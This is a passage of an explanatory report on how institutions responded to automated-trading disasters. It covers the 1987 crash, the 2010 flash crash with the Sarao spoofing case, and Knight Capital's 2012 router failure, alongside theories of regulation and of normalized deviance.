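# How institutions responded to automated trading disasters, and what that suggests about AI failures

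## What is automated trading, and how can a response to its failures be judged?

In automated trading, software decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size and destination. A pension fund may use it to sell a large holding gradually over a day, while a specialist firm may use it to buy and sell thousands of times an hour for a tiny profit on each trade. Automated trading now accounts for most of the volume on the large stock and futures exchanges.

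Since 2010 such software has also caused crashes and large losses, some within minutes, and regulators have published detailed accounts of several. These accounts help show what institutions do after a new technology fails in public. Governments and customers may turn against the technology, regulators may write rules that last, or people may get used to the failures. The same responses are possible for AI, which has a much shorter record of failures.

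### How an order moves a price

A share is part ownership of a company. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The best-known stock futures follow an index, such as the S&P 500, so an investor can sell "the market" in one trade. The prices of futures and shares normally move together because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell whichever is more expensive. Their trades also spread selling pressure from one market to the other.

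An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a list of the offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and profit from the gap between the two prices. A market maker that bids $10.00 and asks $10.01 earns a cent on every share it buys and sells at those prices. It loses money if the price drops while it is holding shares, so it has a good reason to cancel its bids when everybody else is selling.

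Here is the buying side of an invented book for a share that last traded at $10.00.

| Bid price | Shares wanted on a calm day | Shares wanted after buyers withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 500 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 800 | 200 |
| $9.98 | 1,200 | 0 |
| $9.97 | 1,500 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 2,000 | 300 |
| $9.50 | 2,500 | 400 |
| $8.00 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose an investor orders the sale of 3,000 shares at whatever price buyers will pay. On the calm day, the order fills the top three bids, which total 2,500 shares, and the last 500 shares sell at $9.97. The price falls by 3 cents and the seller collects $29,953. After the market makers have cancelled most of their bids, the same order sells 1,000 shares at $9.50 or more and the other 2,000 at $8.00. The price falls by 20 percent and the seller collects $25,768, though nothing about the company has changed. The market has lost liquidity, the ease with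 which people can trade an asset without moving its price much.

The second sale also leaves the book empty, so the next seller must take any stray bid further down. On 6 May 2010, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $40 to one cent in three seconds (Leinweber, 2011, *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes*). Prices that low attract buyers, so the fall may soon reverse. A flash crash is a very fast fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

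Large investors try to avoid this with an execution algorithm, software that splits a large order into small ones and sends them by a set rule. It might sell 100 shares every minute or sell in proportion to what others are trading, and it might stop below a certain price. This gives bids time to refill between orders. The method depends on buyers coming back, and an algorithm with no price limit keeps selling even if they don't.

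High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading at very high speed and volume, usually with positions held only briefly. Many HFT firms are market makers, and they can cancel bids so quickly that the order book changes from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one before a person notices. Estimates of HFT's share of trading around 2010 varied widely. *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a review for the UK government, cites one estimate of over 77 percent of transactions in the UK market and another of about 25 percent for futures.

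### The crash of 1987

The argument over computers and market crashes is older than HFT. On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. President Reagan gave a task force under Nicholas Brady 60 days to find out why. The task force's report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced the first falls, the week before, to poor trade figures and a bill to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers. It put much of the blame for what followed on mechanical selling, above all portfolio insurance.

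Portfolio insurance was a strategy in which a pension fund used a computer model to determine how much of its money to keep in shares at each level of the market. After a 10 percent fall in prices, the model's rules typically required the fund to sell more than 20 percent of the portfolio. Portfolio insurance counts as automated trading because a model set the size of the orders, even though people still carried out much of the trading.

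One fund could follow such a rule without trouble, but by October 1987 funds holding between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares were following it together. The market had lost about 10 percent by the close on Friday 16 October. Under their models, portfolio insurers needed to make at least $12 billion of sales, but they had managed less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that the rest was coming and sold ahead of it. On Monday three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, plus futures worth $2.8 billion. On the New York exchange, dealers called specialists each had the sole right to make a market in certain shares and in return had to keep trading orderly. Their combined buying power that morning was at most $3 billion. The day's four largest sellers of stock sold $2.85 billion between them.

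The Brady report called this an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had planned as though it could sell to the buyers available on a calm day, but then all the funds needed the same buyers at once.

The models' contribution to the crash is less certain than the report's summary suggests. The three insurers' sales made up less than a tenth of the day's stock trading, and London was already down 10 percent before New York opened. There is stronger evidence from the futures market, where portfolio insurers accounted for more than 40 percent of Monday's volume, excluding market makers' own trades. The Dow fell almost 9 percent in just over two hours around midday, while the insurers' selling intensified.

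The task force's recommendations included circuit breakers, which automatically halt or limit trading when prices move too far, and a single agency to coordinate the oversight of shares, futures and options. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers later in 1988, and revised versions are still in force. But in 2010 shares and futures still had separate regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The two proposals came from the same report but had quite different results, which is a reason to judge responses rule by rule instead of asking whether a crash "led to reform".

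### Three outcomes and their signs

In this report, backlash means public, political or commercial rejection that restricts use of the technology itself. Lasting regulation means a binding rule, adopted or sped up after a failure, that is still in force and enforced at least five years later. Normalization means failures recur and people treat them as routine, so they no longer prompt new rules or much attention.

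| Outcome | Signs of it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Bans, taxes aimed at the technology, customers taking their business elsewhere | Use holds steady or grows |
| Lasting regulation | Adoption of a rule, its survival for five years, penalties for breaking it | Repeal, broad exemptions, no enforcement |
| Normalization | Similar failures recur, attention shrinks, no rule changes | A later failure brings a serious inquiry or a new rule |

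These tests are deliberately demanding. Angry hearings and hostile headlines do not count as backlash if trading carries on as before, and a rule that no regulator enforces does not count as lasting regulation, even if it stays on the books for decades. The outcomes can also overlap. A crash may drive some customers away and also produce a rule, and ten years later a similar fault may pass without comment because the rule works.

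That last case shows why we need to distinguish between kinds of normalization. Sometimes people stop paying attention because safeguards now contain the failure. For example, when a pre-trade control (an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market) stops a mistaken order, the firm loses little, no newspaper reports the mistake, and nobody holds a public inquiry or needs to.

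In other cases people have learned to ignore a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. When damage appeared, they analysed it, decided that a second ring would back up the first, and classed it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan (1997) writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that this decision set a precedent, and that they then accepted more risk flight by flight.

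Her account is uncomfortable because she found no villains. The engineers who protested the night before the launch had recommended flying for years, and the managers had followed every launch rule. The warnings were hard to interpret at the time because undamaged flights followed damaged ones, and the worst damage until then came after a run of cold nights that nobody expected to recur. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and the engineers took its regularity as assurance that they understood it.

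From outside, contained failures and ignored warnings look much the same, because in both cases incidents recur and interest drops. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the harm from each incident has shrunk, whether a safeguard stopped it or the market happened to recover by itself, and whether anyone still investigates near misses. Leinweber reported that by February 2011 small flash crashes had become so common that traders' websites carried jokes about the "flash crash du jour". This is good evidence that traders had grown used to the crashes, but we would need to know why the crashes stayed small to tell whether they were contained failures or ignored warnings.

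### What theory predicts

Researchers who study disasters and regulation have examined each step in this sequence: attention, new rules, the survival of those rules, and the next failure. Their work is useful here because their predictions differ.

The classic account of public attention is the issue-attention cycle, which Anthony Downs proposed in 1972. A problem exists largely unnoticed until the public discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it. People then realize what a solution would require, interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. On this view, attention normally shrinks after a crash, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. Government may still be more active at the end of the cycle than at the beginning. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, examined 2,071 creations, replacements and closures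 of US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Reorganizations are a rough measure of policy, and decades are a coarse unit, but the result suggests that a lack of newspaper coverage does not mean government is inactive.

Thomas Birkland studies when new rules become possible. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare and harmful (or a sign of harm to come), that affects a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. A flash crash fits this definition well. Such an event can open a short window for change, but *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, stresses that many disasters set off no serious push for new policy. Windows tend to open after experience has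 built up over several events. School shootings in the United States, for example, draw enormous attention but seldom change policy. Unlike Downs, Birkland expects that change can last when it does come.

The law professor John Coffee is more pessimistic about what happens next. Investors are numerous and scattered, while the financial industry is compact and well funded, so the industry usually gets its way. A crisis lets political entrepreneurs organize investors for long enough to pass a law. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that implementation then becomes equivocal, enforcement weakens and the legislature starts to dismantle the law. He calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve" and traces it in two US laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If he is right, counting rules a year after a crash measures the response at its peak,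 and the five-year test is meant to avoid that.

Rules against trading accidents may follow a flatter curve. Coffee's examples pit the industry against investors, whereas a firm whose software malfunctions may be the main victim. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, observe that regulators and brokers both want to avoid catastrophic failures. They also argue that punishment is poorly suited to accidents, because a firm that suspects a fault may keep trading for fear of being penalized if it stops. So enforcement, treated above as a sign that a rule has lasted, does not prove that the rule makes markets safer.

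After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some systems cannot avoid serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that these systems are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. He added that extra safeguards make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. A test of a new safety system, for example, helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2021) concluded, from 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm, that automated markets are both complex and tightly coupled.

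Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will recur whatever regulators do. It is hard to refute because it doesn't predict when the next accident will happen, so a decade without one could be luck or just the normal gap between accidents. But the theory also predicts that the safeguards themselves will cause some later failures, which can be tested against the record.

Vaughan also predicts recurrence, but for a different reason, because every incident that ends without disaster makes the next one easier to accept. Even a full investigation may not stop this. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing at launch, and the inquiry's report echoed the findings on Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that a woman at a NASA lunch afterwards told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

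### When a rule follows a disaster

A disaster does not necessarily cause the rules that come after it. DeLeo and colleagues point out that a new law is not even evidence that anyone has learned something, because many such laws just give more money to existing programs. Proposals also tend to exist before the disaster. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, so it hastened a law that people already wanted. Hastening a law matters, which is why the definition of lasting regulation includes rules that a failure only hastened, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the disaster produced the law.

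The first things to check are who proposed the rule and whether they did so before the failure. The regulator's stated reasons also matter, as does how closely the rule matches what went wrong. Comparing countries can help, since a similar rule adopted at the same time in a country without such a failure suggests a common trend.

The circuit breakers of 1988 meet most of these criteria. The task force recommended them within three months of the crash and gave the crash as its reason. It is less clear that they addressed the fault. A halt would have given buyers time to gather, but it would not have removed the sales still due under the models, and part of Monday's fall came after reports that the New York exchange might close. The crash very probably led to the circuit breakers, but that does not show that they would have prevented it.

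The choice of cases also has to start from the failures, not from the rules now in force. Someone who traces current rules back to their origins will find a disaster behind many of them, but will miss the disasters that led to nothing.

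## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and who was blamed?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. At its low, the Dow was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9 percent. Investigators largely agree on the order of events but still disagree about the cause. Over the next five years, suspicion shifted from a careless typist to a fund manager's software, and then to a man trading from his home in west London.

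### The crash minute by minute

Investors were already nervous that morning. The Greek debt crisis had led to violence in Athens the day before, and the cost of insuring against a Greek default was rising. By early afternoon the Dow was down more than 300 points. Bids were getting scarcer for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and more money changes hands in E-minis than in any other US product that tracks a stock index.

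SEC and CFTC staff finished their main report on the crash in September 2010, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length. The staff's account starts at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large portfolio of shares against a further fall. The company set an execution algorithm to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". No trader had changed position by so much in one day since the start of the year.

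At first there were enough buyers. HFT firms and other market makers bought many of the contracts, as did some long-term investors. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the S&P 500 stocks. These trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

HFT firms do not keep what they buy for long, so they soon began selling too, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Trading volume was very high, but few buyers were keeping the contracts. The staff called this rapid reselling between HFT firms a "hot-potato" effect.

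By 2:45:28 the whole order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell. At that moment a safeguard on the exchange, the stop logic, halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It guards against chains of stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell immediately when the price drops to a level the investor has chosen. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. When a chain of them would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the system stops all trades for a few seconds, during which traders can still add, change or cancel orders. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price soon began to climb.

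CME Group credits the pause with the recovery. The timing fits well, but low prices also attract buyers, and one event is not enough to separate the two effects. Between 2:45 and 3:08, long-term buyers added more than 110,000 contracts to their holdings, over 12 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. The algorithm sold its remaining contracts as the market recovered and finished at about 2:51.

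Many shares were still falling at that point. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the times for Accenture's fall to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange switched trading in Accenture to a slow mode at 2:46:10, to give buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges had no such rule, so sellers' orders went to them, although they may have had fewer bids. The shares hit their low at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had turned.

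The one-cent bid in that trade was a stub quote, a bid so low that the market maker never expected anyone to accept it. Market makers with a duty to quote prices could satisfy that duty by posting stub quotes. Once the higher bids were gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. Many of those orders were stop-loss orders from ordinary investors.

Most of the market escaped this second stage. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that about 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 p.m. price throughout the crash. ETFs were hit hardest, making up about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more.

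By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Sales at half the 2:40 price stood, and the sellers had to accept the loss. The market-wide circuit breakers, which date from 1988, had not triggered because the first required a 10 percent fall in the Dow.

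### Why more trading led to more selling

Tying sales to volume usually makes sense because a busy market can absorb more. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, so it can be high even when few traders want to keep them. CME Group's figures for the E-mini show that the sales target grew that afternoon.

| Time (Eastern) | Contracts traded | 9 percent of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 6,649 |
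| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 14,555 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 22,289 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 24,848 |

The algorithm's target pace nearly quadrupled in 15 minutes, though the fund company had not changed its plan. Some of the extra trading volume could have come from the algorithm's own sales, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm begins by selling 900. If a pension fund buys the 900 and keeps them, total volume is 10,900. The algorithm then sells 981 in the next minute, and its sales level off at 989. Now suppose HFT firms buy the contracts and pass them around, so that each changes hands eight times within the minute. The same 900 sales now add 7,200 contracts to the volume, bringing it to 17,200. The algorithm sells 1,548 contracts in the second minute and 2,015 in the third, and its sales level off at about 3,200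 a minute, more than three times the original pace.

If each contract changes hands *k* times, each minute's volume equals 10,000 plus 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume. When 0.09*k* is less than 1, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*k*). If each contract changes hands 12 times, 0.09*k* is 1.08, and the sales keep growing until the order runs out.

The real loop was probably weaker than this. Many other people were selling on 6 May, and much of the HFT firms' trading had nothing to do with the fund company's contracts. The algorithm also fell behind its target of nine percent of volume, selling about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 instead of roughly 41,000. Part of the gap arose because the rule used the previous minute's volume, which is always lower than current volume when trading is speeding up. The design was dangerous, but the published figures do not show how much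 of the fall it caused.

### From a typing error to a large seller

The first popular theory was a "fat finger", traders' slang for a typing error in an order. CME Group said the next day that it had found no technical fault on its side (CME Group (2010)). In its paper of 10 May, it said its system rejected any single E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, a limit meant to catch such errors. CME thought differences in rules between stock exchanges might have caused the trouble.

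Regulators were under pressure to find an answer quickly. On 11 May Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that "We don't know" was "simply not acceptable" (Chilton (2010), in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*). Twelve days after the crash, the two agencies' staff published their preliminary report. They had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. They listed six working hypotheses, including the link between futures and shares, the disappearance of bids, stub quotes, stop-loss orders and the clash between exchanges' rules.

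The May report already mentioned the big seller, but only as one item among many. The staff described a trader who entered only sell orders from about 2:32 to 2:51 and accounted for an average of 9 percent of the volume. They added that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. Readers in May had little reason to single out this trader as the cause.

The main report, which the agencies released on 1 October, gave the sale a much larger role. The staff still described a market under strain, with high volatility and thin bids, but now said the sale had set off the crash. They did not name the seller. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas, citing an unnamed source who had spoken to the Associated Press. The article opened by saying that one firm's computer order had "triggered"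 the plunge. Chilton read the same report and concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

CME Group objected on the day of the release. It called the sale a legitimate hedge and gave figures to show that the sale was too small to have caused the crash (CME Group (2010)). The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume. The seller made less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

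CME Group had an interest in clearing its own market and its customer of blame. Its first figure, the day's volume of 5.7 million, counts a contract again each time it changes hands, so it is a poor measure of how many contracts buyers were willing to hold. A better comparison is with the holdings of HFT firms and other short-term traders, which Kirilenko and colleagues found never exceeded 6,000 contracts in total. Even the 35,000 contracts that the algorithm sold before the low were far more than these traders would hold, so investors with longer horizons had to buy the rest. CME's 5 percent figure is a stronger objection. If other sellers made 95 percent of the sales in the worst minutes, the fund company may have started or worsened the fall, but it did not cause it alone.

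### The case against Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a 37-year-old trader from Hounslow, west London, at the request of US prosecutors. Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015) reported that US regulators had never before alleged that market manipulation played a role in the crash.

The charges concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015), Sarao asked a software company in June 2009 for a "cancel if close" function. The resulting program placed several orders to sell E-minis, usually three or four price steps above the best offer. Each was for hundreds of contracts, while the average order in the market was for seven.

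Other traders could see these orders because the exchange displays the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices. But whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders by the same amount, so hardly anyone could trade with them. The price fell because there seemed to be many more sellers. Meanwhile, Sarao sold real contracts and bought them back at a slightly lower price. When he turned the program off, the price usually recovered, so he could also profit by buying before he turned it off and selling afterwards.

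On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 Eastern time. By the end it had six sell orders open, each for 600 contracts, and it had changed or replaced its orders more than 19,000 times. These orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. CFTC (2015) valued this selling pressure at nearly $200 million. Sarao made $879,018 that day after fees.

The complaint also contains two facts that weaken the case that Sarao caused the crash. First, his main program's last orders disappeared at 2:40:12, more than five minutes before the low, so it was off during the steepest fall. His spoofing did not stop altogether, since he placed 135 other large sell orders between 1:33 and 2:45 and cancelled all but three. Second, he had also run the program for more than three hours on 27 April and again on 4 May, making $821,389 and $876,823, and the market did not crash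 on either day. Spoofing on this scale was clearly not enough by itself to cause a crash, but it may have weakened the market before the large sale arrived. On a sample of days in April and May 2010, the prosecution's consultants found that sell orders outnumbered buy orders by about 3,000 contracts while the program was running, compared with an average imbalance of about 500 otherwise.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the claim against more detailed records. They examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. Records of completed trades leave out nearly all the orders at issue in a spoofing case. The researchers judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and found that the staff's explanation, a large sale in an already weak market, fitted the data.

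The CFTC's formal claim was more modest than the headlines. It alleged that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which in turn contributed to the conditions for the crash. No trial tested this claim. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted the CFTC's allegations in a proposed settlement that included more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban (CFTC (2016)). The admission adds little to the evidence about what moved the market, because it mainly shows what Sarao was willing to sign.

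The spoofing charge relied on a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act (Fortune, 2016), which Congress passed two months after the crash. The spoofing count in the original complaint concerned a day in March 2014. For 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, prosecutors relied on older offences of fraud and manipulation.

Sarao originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. On 28 January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for no more jail time because he had helped them identify other market cheats (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

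The case also raises questions about supervision, because CME Group had contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders that he had entered and then cancelled before the market opened. It followed up with a letter, dated the day of the crash, which told him that orders at that hour had to be genuine. He told his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass", and he continued for years. According to a lawyer quoted in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*, the authorities finally acted because a whistle-blower had studied the crash, not because of their own analysis.

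### What economists found in the trading records

Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether HFT firms had behaved differently during the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May, showing the buyer's and seller's accounts. They used the first three days to identify short-term traders, meaning accounts that bought and sold a lot but kept returning to a small position. They classed the 16 most active of these accounts as HFT firms and the rest as market makers. The HFT firms did almost a third of the trading on 6 May. The study compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

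HFT firms kept to their usual trading pattern during the crash, while market makers changed theirs. This is evidence against the idea that HFT firms suddenly began trading in a more harmful way. But their usual trading may itself be a problem when bids are scarce. On normal days they tended to buy just before the price rose, often taking a large share of the last contracts on offer at the old price. Slightly slower traders end up selling to them just before the rise, and so have a reason to withdraw from the market.

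The study is not an independent check on the official account. Everyone who wrote it had worked for the CFTC as an employee or contractor, and the September report drew on an early version of the study's analysis. The study also used only futures data, so it cannot explain why some shares fell to a cent.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, studied the link between markets using detailed records of prices and of the large seller's own trades. Arbitrage normally lets someone selling E-minis in Chicago benefit from buyers of SPY in other places. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link broke down during the crash, so the seller had only the bids in the E-mini book to rely on and selling there became extremely expensive. They call their evidence "suggestive". If they are right, the same order might have done far less damage with arbitrage working, and the order's size matters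 less than the staff's account implies.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, had claimed that the algorithm never sent orders priced to trade immediately. Waiting for buyers would have put less pressure on the price than taking the best bids. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the algorithm's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The algorithm therefore sold more aggressively than Nanex thought, but less crudely than "without regard to price" suggests.

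Another dispute is whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara developed a measure called volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN). It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates the imbalance between buying and selling in each. If buyers initiated trades for 300 of a block's 1,000 contracts and sellers for the other 700, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. A high value suggests that some traders know something others don't, so market makers are likely to lose money and may stop trading. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash and regarded VPIN as a possible early warning.

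Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko repeated the analysis but found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that most of its predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading volume. The measure depends heavily on how one decides whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Easley's group inferred this from price changes over short intervals, a method that Andersen and Bondarenko found made errors just when markets were busy and volatile. Easley and his co-authors defended their measure in a reply. A warning signal must also avoid false alarms on ordinary days, which a single crash cannot test. These objections make VPIN weak evidence that regulators missed a clear warning.

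### How the choice of culprit favoured different remedies

Nearly everyone who studied the crash accepts that bids were thin before 2:32, that a very large sale then arrived, and that short-term traders would hold only a small part of it. Most also agree that stub quotes and badly matched exchange rules turned a 5 percent fall into absurd prices for some shares. It is still unclear what would have happened without the fund company's algorithm, without Sarao, or with arbitrage intact, because the day can't be rerun.

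Each answer suggests a different remedy. If the algorithm was at fault, fund managers and brokers should put price limits on such software. If the main problem was that market makers left, regulators might require them to keep making serious bids, and the preliminary report promised a review of their obligations. A focus on Sarao favours surveillance and prosecution, and Aldrich and colleagues worried that catching spoofers could become a substitute for changing the market's structure.

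The parties' responses tended to match their interests. CME Group, which runs futures markets, thought most of the changes were needed in the share markets. It asked regulators to require trading pauses like its own, end stub quotes and set common rules for cancelling trades. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), which represents firms that trade with their own money, welcomed a September report whose account of the crash began with a fund company's order.

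Trading pauses were the easiest remedy to agree on because they made sense under almost every theory of what caused the crash. A pause gives buyers time to return whether the selling comes from a fund, a spoofer or a typing error. On 18 May 2010, the agencies' staff were still considering six hypotheses, but they already expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual shares.

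## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

There is little dispute about what went wrong at Knight Capital, although investigators still argue about the cause of the 2010 flash crash. On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at this US broker and market maker sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. CBS News' *SEC head calls software glitch "unacceptable"* reports that the loss was nearly four times what the firm had earned in the previous year.

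Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US listed shares, partly for itself and partly for customers such as online brokers. After the flash crash, it reported that it had traded a record 16.5 billion shares that day and that its systems "never went down".

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the fullest account of the 2012 failure. The order settled the agency's case without Knight admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

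### Old code and a reused flag

Knight sent many of its orders through a router called SMARS. The router received a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent one or more smaller orders, known as child orders, to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and no exchange had more than 300 on offer, the router could buy some from each.

Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled, but this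 did no harm while it was inactive.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a new program for individual investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code to take part and intended it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Setting the flag to "yes" had previously turned on Power Peg, but now it turned on the function for the NYSE program. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server.

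Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

A simplified example shows what happened next. Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time.

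| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Power Peg with its counter | Power Peg after 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 to go, sends another | Sends another |
| 2 | 200 | 100 to go, sends another | Sends another |
| 3 | 300 | Order complete, stops | Sends another |
| 4 | 400 | | Sends another |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | | Sends another |

The customer receives 300 shares, and Knight has to pay for the other 99,700. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

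On 1 August the faulty code processed 212 parent orders from customers. In about 45 minutes the router sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The trades averaged almost 19,000 for each parent order and about 1,500 a second.

### Why nobody stopped it

Knight's first chance to catch the fault came before the market opened, when some customers' orders for early trading ran into the same installation error. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they came in. The name "Power Peg" may also have meant little to anyone who did not remember the function, which the firm had retired nine years earlier.

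After the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the router, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. PMON, the program staff were watching, showed positions only after the trades had happened and could not block an order. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong that morning.

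Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. Treasury & Risk's *Risk Management Practices Investigated In Knight Losses* (2012), which summarizes a Reuters report, says that Knight had no single person in charge of such problems, and that both Knight and the NYSE had to act before the orders stopped.

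Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. Undoing the latest change is a common response when new software misbehaves, so they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the old code, and flagged orders began activating Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC did not say how much of the loss came after this step, but if Knight's orders were spread evenly across the servers, the removal exposed eight times as many new orders to the fault.

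The rollback shows what Perrow meant by a complex and tightly coupled system. A sensible repair made things worse because of a fault nobody knew about, and the router was trading too fast for staff to work out why. A kill switch, which stops a trading system and cancels its open orders at once, would have avoided this problem because staff can use one without knowing what has gone wrong.

### How the orders became a loss

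When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had never meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

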